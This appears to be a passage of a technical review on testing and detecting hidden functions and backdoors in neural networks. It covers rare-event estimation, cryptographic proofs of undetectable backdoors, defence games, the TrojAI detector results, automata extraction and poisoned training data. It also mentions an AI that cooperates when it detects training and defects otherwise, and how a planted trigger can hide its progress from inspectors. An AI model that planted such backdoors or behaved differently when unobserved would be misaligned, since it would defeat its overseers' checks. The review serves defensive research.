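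Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three small transformers and on outputs with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They got the true values from about four billion random inputs per model and input distribution. Both approaches did better than direct sampling with the same budget, and importance sampling did best. For triggers that never occur in testing, they suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. This makes ε positive, but it may still be far too small for any of these methods.

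A later method, from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), divides the rare event into steps. It starts with random internal states of the model, keeps those with the highest scores for the rare output, generates new variants of them, and repeats. Nine steps that each keep one state in ten reach an event with a probability of 10^−9. With the password device, a tester who could read off the number of letters matched so far could estimate ten steps of probability 1/26 each, with perhaps a few thousand attempts in total, but a tester who sees only outputs has no intermediate steps to use.

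Parulekar and Liu found that searching for inputs often gives an estimate of 0 for the rarest outputs, and that the independence assumption tends to make estimates too high. Their own method depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's internal states. It often did better than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tends to overestimate could do better, so the best choice depends on how much harm a missed failure would do.

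If a network chooses its outputs at random, even a single input needs many tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They could also estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 samples by using importance sampling, which here meant altering the model's internal values to make it less safe and then correcting for the change. But rewording a request, even with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one input may be a poor guide to similar ones.

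Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of inputs to a much larger one. For each input they measure the probability q that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They assume that, for the inputs with the highest q, −ln q shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of inputs grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.8, and the tester measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

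| Number of inputs | −ln q for the worst input | q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 5.12 | 0.006 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues chose one of these patterns and fitted it to the ten highest values. When they used 900 inputs to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is strong evidence that small tests can predict the results of larger ones for the many behaviours that become gradually more likely from one input to the next.

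A hidden function with a sharp trigger does not follow the trend that the forecast relies on. If one input in ten million contains the trigger and always causes the behaviour, the ten worst inputs out of 1,000 will almost certainly be ordinary ones. The forecast for ten million inputs then extrapolates from those ordinary inputs and misses the trigger. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to show how the most extreme inputs behave. They also assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adapt their inputs to the model.

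## Hidden functions planted on purpose, and methods of detecting them

Someone who plants a hidden function can choose a trigger that random test inputs almost never contain and give it to whoever will use it, so sampling bounds lose most of their value. A complete test suite has a similar weakness if the planter knows how many extra states the suite allows for. For example, a suite that covers ten states beyond a one-state specification misses an eleven-letter password.

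Someone who plants a backdoor needs the network to do its ordinary job well enough for users to accept it, and the backdoor should not go off by accident. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* that unintended patterns may also activate a backdoor, which could alert the user.

### Telling a clean network from a backdoored one

Cryptographers describe the tester's problem as a game. A referee has two networks, one clean and one with a backdoor, and tosses a coin to decide which one the tester gets. The tester can enter any inputs, choosing each based on earlier outputs, and then guesses which network it was. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no tester with a realistic amount of computing time does noticeably better than a blind guess, which is right half the time. "Realistic" means polynomial in some measure of size, such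 as the length of a secret key.

A long password already comes close to this. If the password device has a random twenty-letter password, a tester who tries a billion sequences per second for a year has less than a two-in-a-trillion chance of finding it, so the tester's chance of winning the game is almost exactly 1/2.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors for which no efficient black-box tester wins this game. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends such limits to some testers who also see the weights.

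Neither result needs a recurrent network, let alone a Turing-complete one. The 2022 theorem covers classifiers of every kind, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, and the networks in the 2026 paper are feedforward. In the 2022 theorem, as with the long password, the obstacle is limited computing time, because a tester who could run every input in a finite set would find those that trigger the backdoor. The 2026 result is stronger because clean and backdoored networks are statistically so similar, weights included, that even a tester with unlimited computing time could do little better than guess which kind a network is. Limited computing time only keeps outsiders from finding inputs that do what the backdoor does, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that an exhaustive search would find them.

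### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A tester searching for a backdoor in advance has to guess its trigger, but a monitor running while the network is in use receives the trigger when someone enters it to activate the backdoor. The monitor only has to detect that something is wrong with the network's answer to that input.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem for functions with yes-or-no outputs. Their game between an attacker and a defender has four steps:

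1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a given class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but the probability that it differs on a random input must be at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

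The attacker knows the defender's strategy, and the defender gets a complete description of the function. The attacker's only real handicap is that the trigger is picked at random after f is chosen. Without this rule, the defender could be helpless even against very simple functions, such as those that answer "yes" to one password and "no" to everything else. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could make it the password of f and give f* some other random password. In both cases the defender would see a function with a password and an input unrelated to that password.

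How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible combination of answers to them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the devices that accept exactly the numbers above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because any single number can get either answer, but no such device accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. The class of all functions on a set of 1,000 inputs has VC dimension 1,000.

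Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The defender records the given function's outputs on random inputs and uses only that data to predict its output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output.

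Larger samples make the prediction more accurate but are more likely to include an input on which the backdoored function differs from the clean one. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) inputs per sample, so at most one sample in five includes such an input. For d = 10 and ε = one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender loses at most about 0.015% of the time.

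If ε is around 1/d or more, the attacker can restrict the distribution to d inputs that the class shatters and change the answer to one of them. Since every combination of answers occurs in the class, no one can infer the clean function's answer to that input from the answers to the others.

This defence uses only inputs and outputs. Random tests catch common triggers but are weakest on rare ones, where the monitor works best. The rarer the trigger, the better the monitor does, because a rarer exception is less typical of the class.

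However, the prediction method takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, meaning an algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random examples in polynomial time. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. A recurrent network with enough units can evaluate any such circuit, so the same limit applies to recurrent networks in general. The limit holds even though the defender has the full description of the function and the trigger.

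For some classes of functions, defence is much easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single bit of its input, and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Suppose the clean and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 branches each and disagree on at most one input in 2^60. If the trigger goes through *a* questions in one tree and *b* in the other, the trees also disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. At least one in 2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs does so, so *a* + *b* is at least 60, and the trigger must go through 30 or more questions in one of the trees. In the clean tree, a random input goes through that many less than once in a million times. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag any input that goes through 30 or more.

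This defence needs white-box access but only a single run of the tree. It is unknown whether anything similar works for trained recurrent networks, and Christiano and colleagues have few examples of such defences.

Their interest in backdoors comes from an analogy with an AI system that learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. In that case, nobody chooses the trigger at random. They consider relearning the system's function an unsatisfying defense, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem.

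### The effect of sequence length

The VC dimension of a feedforward network has a limit that depends on its weights and its type of unit. In a recurrent network, it can also grow with the length of the input, as one of Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks shows. Suppose the start state holds a stack of T bits in a single number, and the network removes one bit at every step. When it reads a 1, it stores the bit it has just removed and outputs that bit at the end. There are T sequences of length T that contain exactly one 1, and whoever sets the start state can freely choose the answers to all of them. The VC dimension is therefore at least T, for any T, with the same number of units.

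*Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks* (Koiran and Sontag, 1998) shows that the VC dimension lies roughly between wT and w²T for a network with w weights, sequences of length T, and units built from straight or polynomial pieces, such as clipping units. The monitor therefore gets worse as sequences get longer. For the 64-unit network discussed earlier, which has 4,417 weights, and a trigger probability of one in a billion, the defence would fail at around 200,000 letters, ignoring constant factors and assuming exact numbers.

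Fixed precision stops this growth. A class needs at least 2^d different functions to shatter d inputs, and the 64-unit network with 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^141,344 functions. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 141,344 for sequences of any length.

This makes it possible to combine testing with monitoring. By the 3/N bound, about 640 million clean tests show that ε is small enough for the monitor to win the game at least 99% of the time. Running that many tests on a small network could take minutes or hours.

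The guarantee cannot be achieved in practice, mainly because the monitor would still take exponential time. The guarantee also requires that some network of this size computes the specification exactly, and that the trigger is drawn at random from the test distribution. Someone who plants a hidden function violates the second condition by choosing a trigger that never occurs in testing.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

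A user who only needs correct answers does not need to know whether the network has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The approach works when the correct answers follow a pattern that lets the user work out the answer to one input from the answers to others.

Parity is a simple example. A network reads 100 bits and should report whether the number of 1s in certain positions, which the user does not know, is odd. To get the answer for an input x, the user picks a random sequence r of 100 bits and adds it to x position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The network processes r and the sum separately, from its start state each time, and the user adds the two answers in the same way. If the network is correct, the result is always the correct answer for x.

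Suppose a backdoor reverses the network's answer whenever the first 20 bits of the input match a password, and x starts with that password. Given x directly, the network would return the wrong answer. But r and the sum of x and r are each completely random, so each starts with the password with a probability of only about one in a million. The user therefore gets the correct answer to x with a probability of at least 99.9998%, and repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote makes an error even less likely.

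For functions of this kind, correcting the answers removes the weakness of random testing. After N clean tests on uniformly random inputs, the 3/N bound applies to each of the two answers that the user adds, so the corrected answer to any input, including one an attacker chose, is wrong with a probability below 6/N.

According to Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found efficient methods for correcting individual answers when the correct function is close to linear or close to a polynomial. For functions that are roughly a combination of a few parities, the methods can produce an entire clean model. They need only black-box access, but they do not conflict with the 2022 theorem, because that theorem concerns detection. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who helped prove the theorem, compares such cleaning to hand sanitizer, which people can use without knowing whether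 their hands are dirty.

The task itself must have this structure, and most tasks that people train networks for do not. For example, mixing a film review with random words does not produce two other reviews from which one could calculate whether the first was positive.

### The TrojAI programme

The theorems do not settle how well detectors work on ordinary backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the programme's scenario, a buyer receives a finished network from someone else and wants to check it automatically, without having seen the training.

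The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised the work in rounds. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of networks, about half of them with backdoors, and published some with labels so that research teams could develop detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on networks the teams had never seen. The programme produced 19,264 networks in total. The detectors received each network's weights, so they could do much more than a tester who sees only inputs and outputs.

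Two rounds in 2021 used text classifiers that labelled reviews positive or negative. A fixed transformer turned the words into numbers, and a small trained network, often an LSTM or a GRU, produced the label. The March round had 2,664 classifiers. NIST released 1,656 for training and kept 504 for testing and 504 to check whether detectors had merely adapted to the test set. The April round had 1,008, of which only 48 were public. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST cut the training sets over time to encourage detectors that did not depend on hundreds of similar examples.

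The triggers in the text rounds were words or short phrases inserted into the text. Random words rarely occurred by accident but were easy to notice. Common phrases were less noticeable, but a user might type one by accident.

The main measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In the next text round, in May 2021, the networks had to pick out names in a text. The 16 detectors that did well enough for NIST to analyse them had an average AUC of 0.90, but they missed 53% of the networks backdoored with one type of word trigger.

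The teams mostly used two methods. One of these, weight analysis, calculates statistics of the weights, such as averages and extremes, and trains a classifier on them to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. One team's version reached an AUC of 0.99 on small networks that detect malware in PDF files and 0.95 on question-answering networks, but only 0.75 on object detectors. The method works less well on larger networks, and it needs labelled networks of the same kind for comparison, which a buyer with a single recurrent network of unknown origin may not have.

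The order of a network's hidden units doesn't affect its behaviour, but it can also make hidden functions harder to detect from the weights. In one experiment on small image classifiers with random starting weights, sorting the weights by size before the analysis raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting made detection worse for networks that all started from the same pre-trained weights, because the positions of their weights carried useful information.

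Trigger inversion instead searches for a change to the input that reliably produces a wrong output. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach of the programme, especially for larger networks, though it takes far more computing time. It also raised false alarms, because networks that nobody had tampered with often responded strongly to some pattern. Reese and colleagues call these cases natural trojans. For instance, a network may have learned to associate cows with grass. Natural trojans are a nuisance to a buyer who suspects sabotage, but they count as hidden functions, like planted ones, for a tester who wants to know whether the network does anything besides its job.

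A detector that scores well on a benchmark can also raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where about half the networks had backdoors, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If only one network in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% would be.

Finding a backdoor does not mean that anyone can remove it. NIST scored removal by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's effect that was eliminated by the fraction of ordinary accuracy that remained, so complete removal with no loss of accuracy would score 1. In a late round on large language models, the best of seven entries averaged 0.52. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be sure a treated network is clean.

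Yang, Iyer and colleagues point out that a recurrent network's memory lets an effect outlast its trigger, so detectors that look at single inputs can miss the backdoor. NIST built a round of 144 networks around a task that requires memory. An agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. In the backdoored versions, a certain pattern of colours on the walls makes the agent turn the wrong way. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent turns, so someone who checked only what it could see at that moment would find nothing unusual.

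## How trained weights differ from constructed ones

Fixed precision is one problem for premise 4 of the argument from Turing-completeness. Another is that only some weights make a network powerful. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and may never reach the weights that worst-case theorems rely on. How much this helps a tester depends on which weights training usually produces.

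### What a million tests add

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a network has a hidden function with a trigger probability ε of one in a billion. As in the earlier example with a 50% prior, N clean tests multiply the odds of a hidden function by (1 − ε)^N. For a million tests this factor is about 0.999, so the probability falls only from 1% to 0.999%. The tester is then about 99% confident that there is no such function, but was almost as confident before the first test. Getting the probability down to 0.1% would take about 2.3 billion clean tests. If evidence about training justified a prior of 0.1%, the tester could start at that probability without running any tests.

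If a tester examined 300 networks trained in the same way and found no hidden function in any of them, the tester could use the 3/N bound to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such networks have one. But the tester would need a reliable way to find hidden functions, which is the original problem. Researchers have therefore mostly studied small tasks, where they know exactly what the network should do and can search thoroughly for departures.

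### Learning a finite-state machine from a network

The numbers in a trained network's hidden state have no obvious meaning, but the network may behave like a small finite-state machine that people can read. Automata learning builds such a machine using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the network's output for one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine gives the same output as the network for every sequence and, if it doesn't, must return a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

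Parity illustrates the standard algorithm, Dana Angluin's L* (1987). Suppose a network accepts a sequence of bits only if the number of 1s is odd. L* starts with the empty sequence, which the network rejects. The network also rejects 0, so L* provisionally treats the two as the same state. The network accepts 1, which must therefore lead to a second state. It also accepts 10 and rejects 11, so neither requires a new state. After these five membership questions, L* proposes a machine with two states, one for even and one for odd.

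If the network also had a ten-bit password that reversed its later answers, those five answers would be the same and L* would propose the same machine. Only the equivalence question could reveal the password. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) notes that a complete test suite, such as the W-method's, can answer this question with a guarantee if the number of states is known. The number of states in a trained network is usually unknown.

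Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the hidden states to look for counterexamples. Their method groups the hidden states into regions, starting with one region that contains them all, and explores the network and the proposed machine side by side.

1. For each sequence it tries, it records which region the network reaches and which state the proposed machine reaches.
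2. If the network and the machine give different answers, the sequence is a counterexample.
3. If two sequences lead to the same region but to different states of the machine, there is a continuation after which the machine answers differently for the two. The method adds this continuation to both sequences and runs the network on them.
4. If the network disagrees with the machine on either one, the method has a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits it and starts again.

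Every counterexample is genuine because the method checks it on the network. But if the method finds none, the network and the machine may still differ, as Weiss and colleagues point out. To save time, the search continues from only one hidden state in each region. In a password device, the hidden state after one matched letter could fall into the same region as the start state, and the search would then never try the second letter of the password.

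The method worked well on simple tasks. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to imitate 54 randomly generated finite-state machines, and in 36 cases the method produced a machine equivalent to the original. It also found the correct machine for each of seven small benchmark tasks in under two seconds. Many of these networks had apparently learned the intended function, or one that the search could not distinguish from it.

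Later work has extended this analysis to more kinds of networks. For example, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes how to extract machines from networks with very large or even infinite alphabets, such as those that read lists of numbers instead of letters.

### Errors that clean test sets missed

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, using an alphabet of 38 characters (letters, digits, the full stop and the @ sign). The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method then found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Each took less than four seconds to find.

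By the 3/N bound, 2,000 tests without an error show that the network errs on less than 0.15% of strings like those in the test set. This may well be true, since the invalid strings in the set were email addresses with a few random changes, and most of those look quite different from "25.net". A random search also found no errors in 400 seconds, which is unsurprising because only about one in two million random six-character strings ends in ".net".

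The network had also learned something much more complicated than the rule for email addresses. After three minutes, L* produced a machine with 134 states that still did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

A tester can find some of these errors without seeing the hidden states. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes a method that won a competition for extracting simple models from trained networks by combining automata learning with systematic tests. For one network, an eight-state machine reproduced every validation answer, but a more thorough search showed that the network had ten states. For another, an 18-state machine disagreed with the network on only two in a million validation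 sequences, but a stronger search found many counterexamples. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that this network had failed to learn its task for all sequences. They found no useful structure in a third network, however long they ran the algorithm.

Larger training sets do not necessarily remove such errors. Gorman and Sproat (2016), in *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*, trained a recurrent network to turn digits into Russian number words, which change with case and gender. They set aside 2.2 million of their 22 million examples for validation, and after a day of training the network's error rate on these was 0%. On another 240,000 examples it still made a few mistakes, such as reading 9801 as 9701. The output was grammatical but named the wrong number, which is worse than a grammatical error in a program that reads text aloud.

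The errors in the 240,000 further examples would have been surprising if all the examples had come from the same distribution. With 2.2 million clean tests, the 3/N bound is about 1.4 errors in a million, so the further examples should contain at most about a third of an error on average. Either the two sets differed in some way, or the 0% was rounded. Hand-written grammars can also contain hidden errors. Gorman and Sproat report that their models exposed several long-standing bugs in hand-written number grammars.

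Later attempts reduced the problem. *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016) found that recurrent networks still made risky errors on numbers, dates and measurements, but that a simple finite-state filter on the output prevented some of them. In *Text normalization using memory augmented neural networks* (2018), a network with an added memory made no such errors on dates but still got some numbers and units wrong, in categories with few training examples. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) describes the errors of large language models on this task as almost non-existent. That is a great improvement for users, but a low error rate does not rule out an error with a one-in-a-billion trigger.

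### When training finds the right machine

Some trained networks behave correctly far beyond the examples they learned from. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network of 100 ReLU units on streaming parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd. They used every sequence of up to ten bits as training data, about 2,000 in total. During training, the error on longer sequences suddenly dropped to zero, at the same time for every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

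They tracked the hidden states to find out why. At first the network gave each training sequence its own hidden state, so the states formed a branching tree and the network had in effect memorised the answers. Later, many hidden states merged until only finitely many remained and every further bit led back to one of them. The resulting finite-state machine had many redundant states, but removing these left the two-state parity machine.

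The explanation assumes that training changes the weights smoothly. The sequences 1 and 100 both contain an odd number of 1s, so they require the same answer after any continuation. If their hidden states are close together and one already produces the right answers, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. Merging the hidden states for 1 and 11 would cause errors because these sequences require different answers. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment required the same answers for every continuation in the training data.

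The theory of complete test suites shows why merging matters. A network that fits all the training data has passed a suite containing every sequence of up to ten bits. For a specification with two states, this suite excludes every faulty device with up to nine states. But a network that has memorised the whole tree can have about 2,000 states, so the suite alone does not determine what it does on the eleventh bit. Merging limits the number of states, and outputs alone can never establish such a limit. The merged hidden states must coincide exactly, because two that are only close could drift apart over a long sequence.

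Merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. When either condition was not met, the network fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on sequences of 100 bits. The boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. Van Rossem and Saxe obtained similar results for tasks based on random finite-state machines, but caution that their theory leaves out several effects of real training and may not suit more complex data.

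### What the training loss prefers

Counting is harder to learn than parity because it needs a new hidden state for every additional letter. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) compared constructed and trained LSTMs on strings of n a's followed by n b's. They hand-built a network with three memory cells that is correct for every n. Then they trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of training settings and chose the network that did best on the validation data.

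The longest training string had n = 21, and the validation strings covered every n from 22 to 71. The chosen network was correct up to n = 72 and failed at 73. Its training strings came from a random process in which each additional pair of letters had a probability of 0.7, so a string with n of at least 73 would occur about five times in a trillion. Random tests from the same process would almost certainly miss the fault, but a tester who deliberately used long strings would find it immediately.

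The trained network had learned to count, but its count decayed slightly. An LSTM keeps its memory intact only if its forget gate is exactly 1, and a gate of 0.99 would halve the count in 69 steps. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to bring its gates so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1.

Training usually discourages weights that large. The loss, which is the number training is meant to minimise, often includes a penalty for large weights, intended to favour simple solutions. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Lan and colleagues compared the lowest loss near the hand-built network with the lowest loss near the best trained one, multiplying each penalty by 0.1.

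| Loss | Near the hand-built network | Near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| With description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The first row shows almost no difference, because the two networks differ mainly on strings too long to occur in the training data. L1 and L2 strongly favour the faulty network.

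The last row measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions. A weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits, and a fraction with a longer numerator or denominator takes more, even if its value is small. This measure favours the correct network. Unlike L1 and L2, it does not count a number that encodes one of Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks as simple just because it is small.

Lan and colleagues examined only weights close to those of a few networks, so a correct network with small weights may exist elsewhere. Their measure is also hard to use in training because it has no derivatives. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem with an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the best. For several counting tasks, they found networks small enough to prove correct for every input.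 Such a proof rules out hidden functions in a trained network with certainty, but it relies on the weights and not on tests. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the search failed to find a solution for correctly nested brackets of two kinds.

Another option is to make the network learn an explicit finite-state machine. In *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks* (2024), Aichernig, König and colleagues add a term to the training loss for this purpose and adjust the network's size until they find the smallest machine that fits. They obtained the correct machine in every case they considered.

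### Sequences longer than any in training

Recurrent language models can also fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied models with state-space and similar recurrent layers. Many of those trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) became much worse at predicting the next token beyond that length.

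More training could make this worse. One model with 85 million parameters handled long texts well until it had trained on more than 7.5 times as much text as a common rule recommends for its size. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's unexplored states hypothesis is that a model reaches hidden states on long texts that never occurred in training, and that if it trains for long enough, it becomes so specialised in the familiar states that it handles the new ones badly. In one model, the spread of hidden-state values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

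The hypothesis was tested by continuing the training from different start states. Starting from random noise did not help the larger models, but starting from the hidden state the model had reached at the end of another text worked for all of them. After 500 such training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens worked well on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. This supports the hypothesis, because it was not enough for the start states to vary. They also had to resemble states that the model actually reaches.

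The parity results fit the same explanation. After enough training, a long sequence of bits only led the parity network back to hidden states it already handled correctly, whereas the language models' hidden states kept changing.

A tester can find this kind of failure with a few long tests, since it affects most long texts. The fix offers less assurance about rare triggers, because it trains the model on hidden states that ordinary texts produce, and an unusual input may lead to a state that no ordinary text produces. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also mainly measured average prediction quality, which would hardly change if the model misbehaved on one text in a billion.

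### Whether a preference for simple functions helps

A training method that favors simple functions seems unlikely to produce a hidden function by accident, because a hidden function normally makes a network more complicated. To estimate how strong this effect could be, suppose the prior probability of a network halves with every additional bit in its description. A random ten-letter password takes 47 bits to write down, so the password alone makes a network with that particular password 2^47 times less probable. But there are about 2^47 possible passwords, so the password's length does not reduce the probability that the network has some password.

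That leaves the bits needed to specify the mechanism that checks the password and changes the output. If the mechanism takes 5 bits, a password of some kind is about 3% as probable as none. If it takes 20 bits, a password is about one millionth as probable. Checking a password takes dozens of specific weights, so the actual number could easily be hundreds of bits. A preference this strict would make accidental passwords practically impossible.

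Ordinary training is not that strict. In the counting experiment, the trained network's description was about 2,000 bits longer than the correct network's. Many of those extra bits are probably irrelevant digits, but they could clearly have held a mechanism that the task did not need. The email network also learned a function far more complicated than its specification.

A better reason to expect few accidental passwords is that training changes weights to reduce errors on the training examples, and no example rewards detecting an arbitrary sequence. The known accidents are consistent with this. For the strings without an @ sign, the misread 9801 and the leaking counter, the training data did not determine the answer precisely enough, and none of these errors involves a long, exact trigger. However, the searches that found them would probably have missed a password, so the lack of known cases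 is only weak evidence that accidental passwords are rare.

A preference for simplicity can also cause hidden functions. Suppose a network learns to recognise leap years from examples between 1950 and 2050. The rule "every fourth year" fits them all and is simpler than the real calendar rule, but it gives the wrong answer for 2100. Errors like this tend to follow a pattern, so a tester who knows the specification can often guess where to look. Well-chosen tests are therefore more likely to find such an error than to find a password.

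### Untrusted data and untrusted trainers

All of this assumes that the training data describe the intended task. If someone has added examples in which a trigger changes the correct answer, the simplest function that fits the data may include the hidden function. Suppose there are 100 such examples, and a network without the trigger mechanism gives each altered answer a probability of one in 1,000. Each example then adds about 10 bits to the description length, or about 1,000 bits in total. A mechanism that takes 300 bits and predicts the altered answers almost perfectly would shorten the description by nearly 700 bits, so a preference for short descriptions would favour the hidden function.

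The merging of hidden states does not protect against hidden functions either. In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, two hidden states merge only if the training data require the same answers after both. Altered training examples would keep the states that follow a trigger separate from the others. Training could then produce a larger finite-state machine in which the hidden function works as reliably as the intended one on inputs of every length.

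Someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor without altering the data. They can train an ordinary network, construct by hand a component that triggers a hidden function when it receives a password, and combine the two into one set of weights. Nothing known about the usual results of training applies to the hand-built component. The prior for a network from an unknown supplier therefore has to include the chance that the supplier planted a backdoor. If the trigger is a long password, tests that find nothing wrong will barely reduce that chance.

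## What access to the weights adds

A tester who sees only outputs has almost no chance of finding a long password, but one who also sees the hidden state may find it quickly. The ten-letter password device described earlier keeps count of the letters matched so far. A tester who can read that count tries letters in the first position until one raises the count to 1, then does the same for each later position. This takes at most 260 attempts instead of up to 1.4 × 10^14.

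Someone who plants a password can keep the hidden state from showing how close an attempt is, even though the state changes with every letter. The network could store the last ten letters, scramble them with a cryptographic function, and compare the result with a stored value. What a tester can establish from the weights therefore depends on how the network computes. It also depends on the method, since some methods only choose better tests and others prove something about every input.

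### Choosing tests by hidden state

Coverage-guided testing divides the possible hidden states into regions and looks for inputs that reach regions earlier tests missed. *DeepCruiser* (2018) measures how many regions and transitions between regions a test suite covers. *testRNN* (2019), by Huang and colleagues, also applies coverage-guided testing to recurrent networks.

Neuron coverage, an older measure, records only which units have become active during testing. *RNN-Test* (2019) used neuron coverage and hidden-state coverage to guide searches for adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered inputs that cause wrong outputs, and found that hidden-state coverage worked better.

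Any failure found this way is real, but full coverage proves nothing about untested inputs, because each region contains many hidden states and the tests may have reached only harmless ones. This kind of search also fails on the scrambled password, because nearly every new sequence of ten letters produces a new hidden state, and none is a better starting point than the others.

### Proofs about the network

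Verification is an attempt to prove that a network has a stated property on every input in a given class. Rice's theorem excludes only a method that works for all networks of unlimited precision, so it does not prevent this.

For sequences of a fixed length, a verifier can treat each step as a separate layer, which turns the recurrent network into a feedforward one. Each ReLU unit is either on (positive) or off (0) at each step. For a given pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input, and a program can check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. But there can be too many patterns to check individually. Two units running for two steps have at most 16, but 16 units running for ten steps have up to 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Verifiers can often skip most of them, but Chen and colleagues' network that evaluates logical formulas shows that some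 cases are hard for every known method.

A proof for sequences of every length needs a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave. The two-unit network that reports the first letter stays at (1, 0) after an initial a and at (0, 1) after an initial b. Its only other hidden state is the starting state, so six calculations, one for each letter in each of the three states, are enough to prove that it is correct on every sequence.

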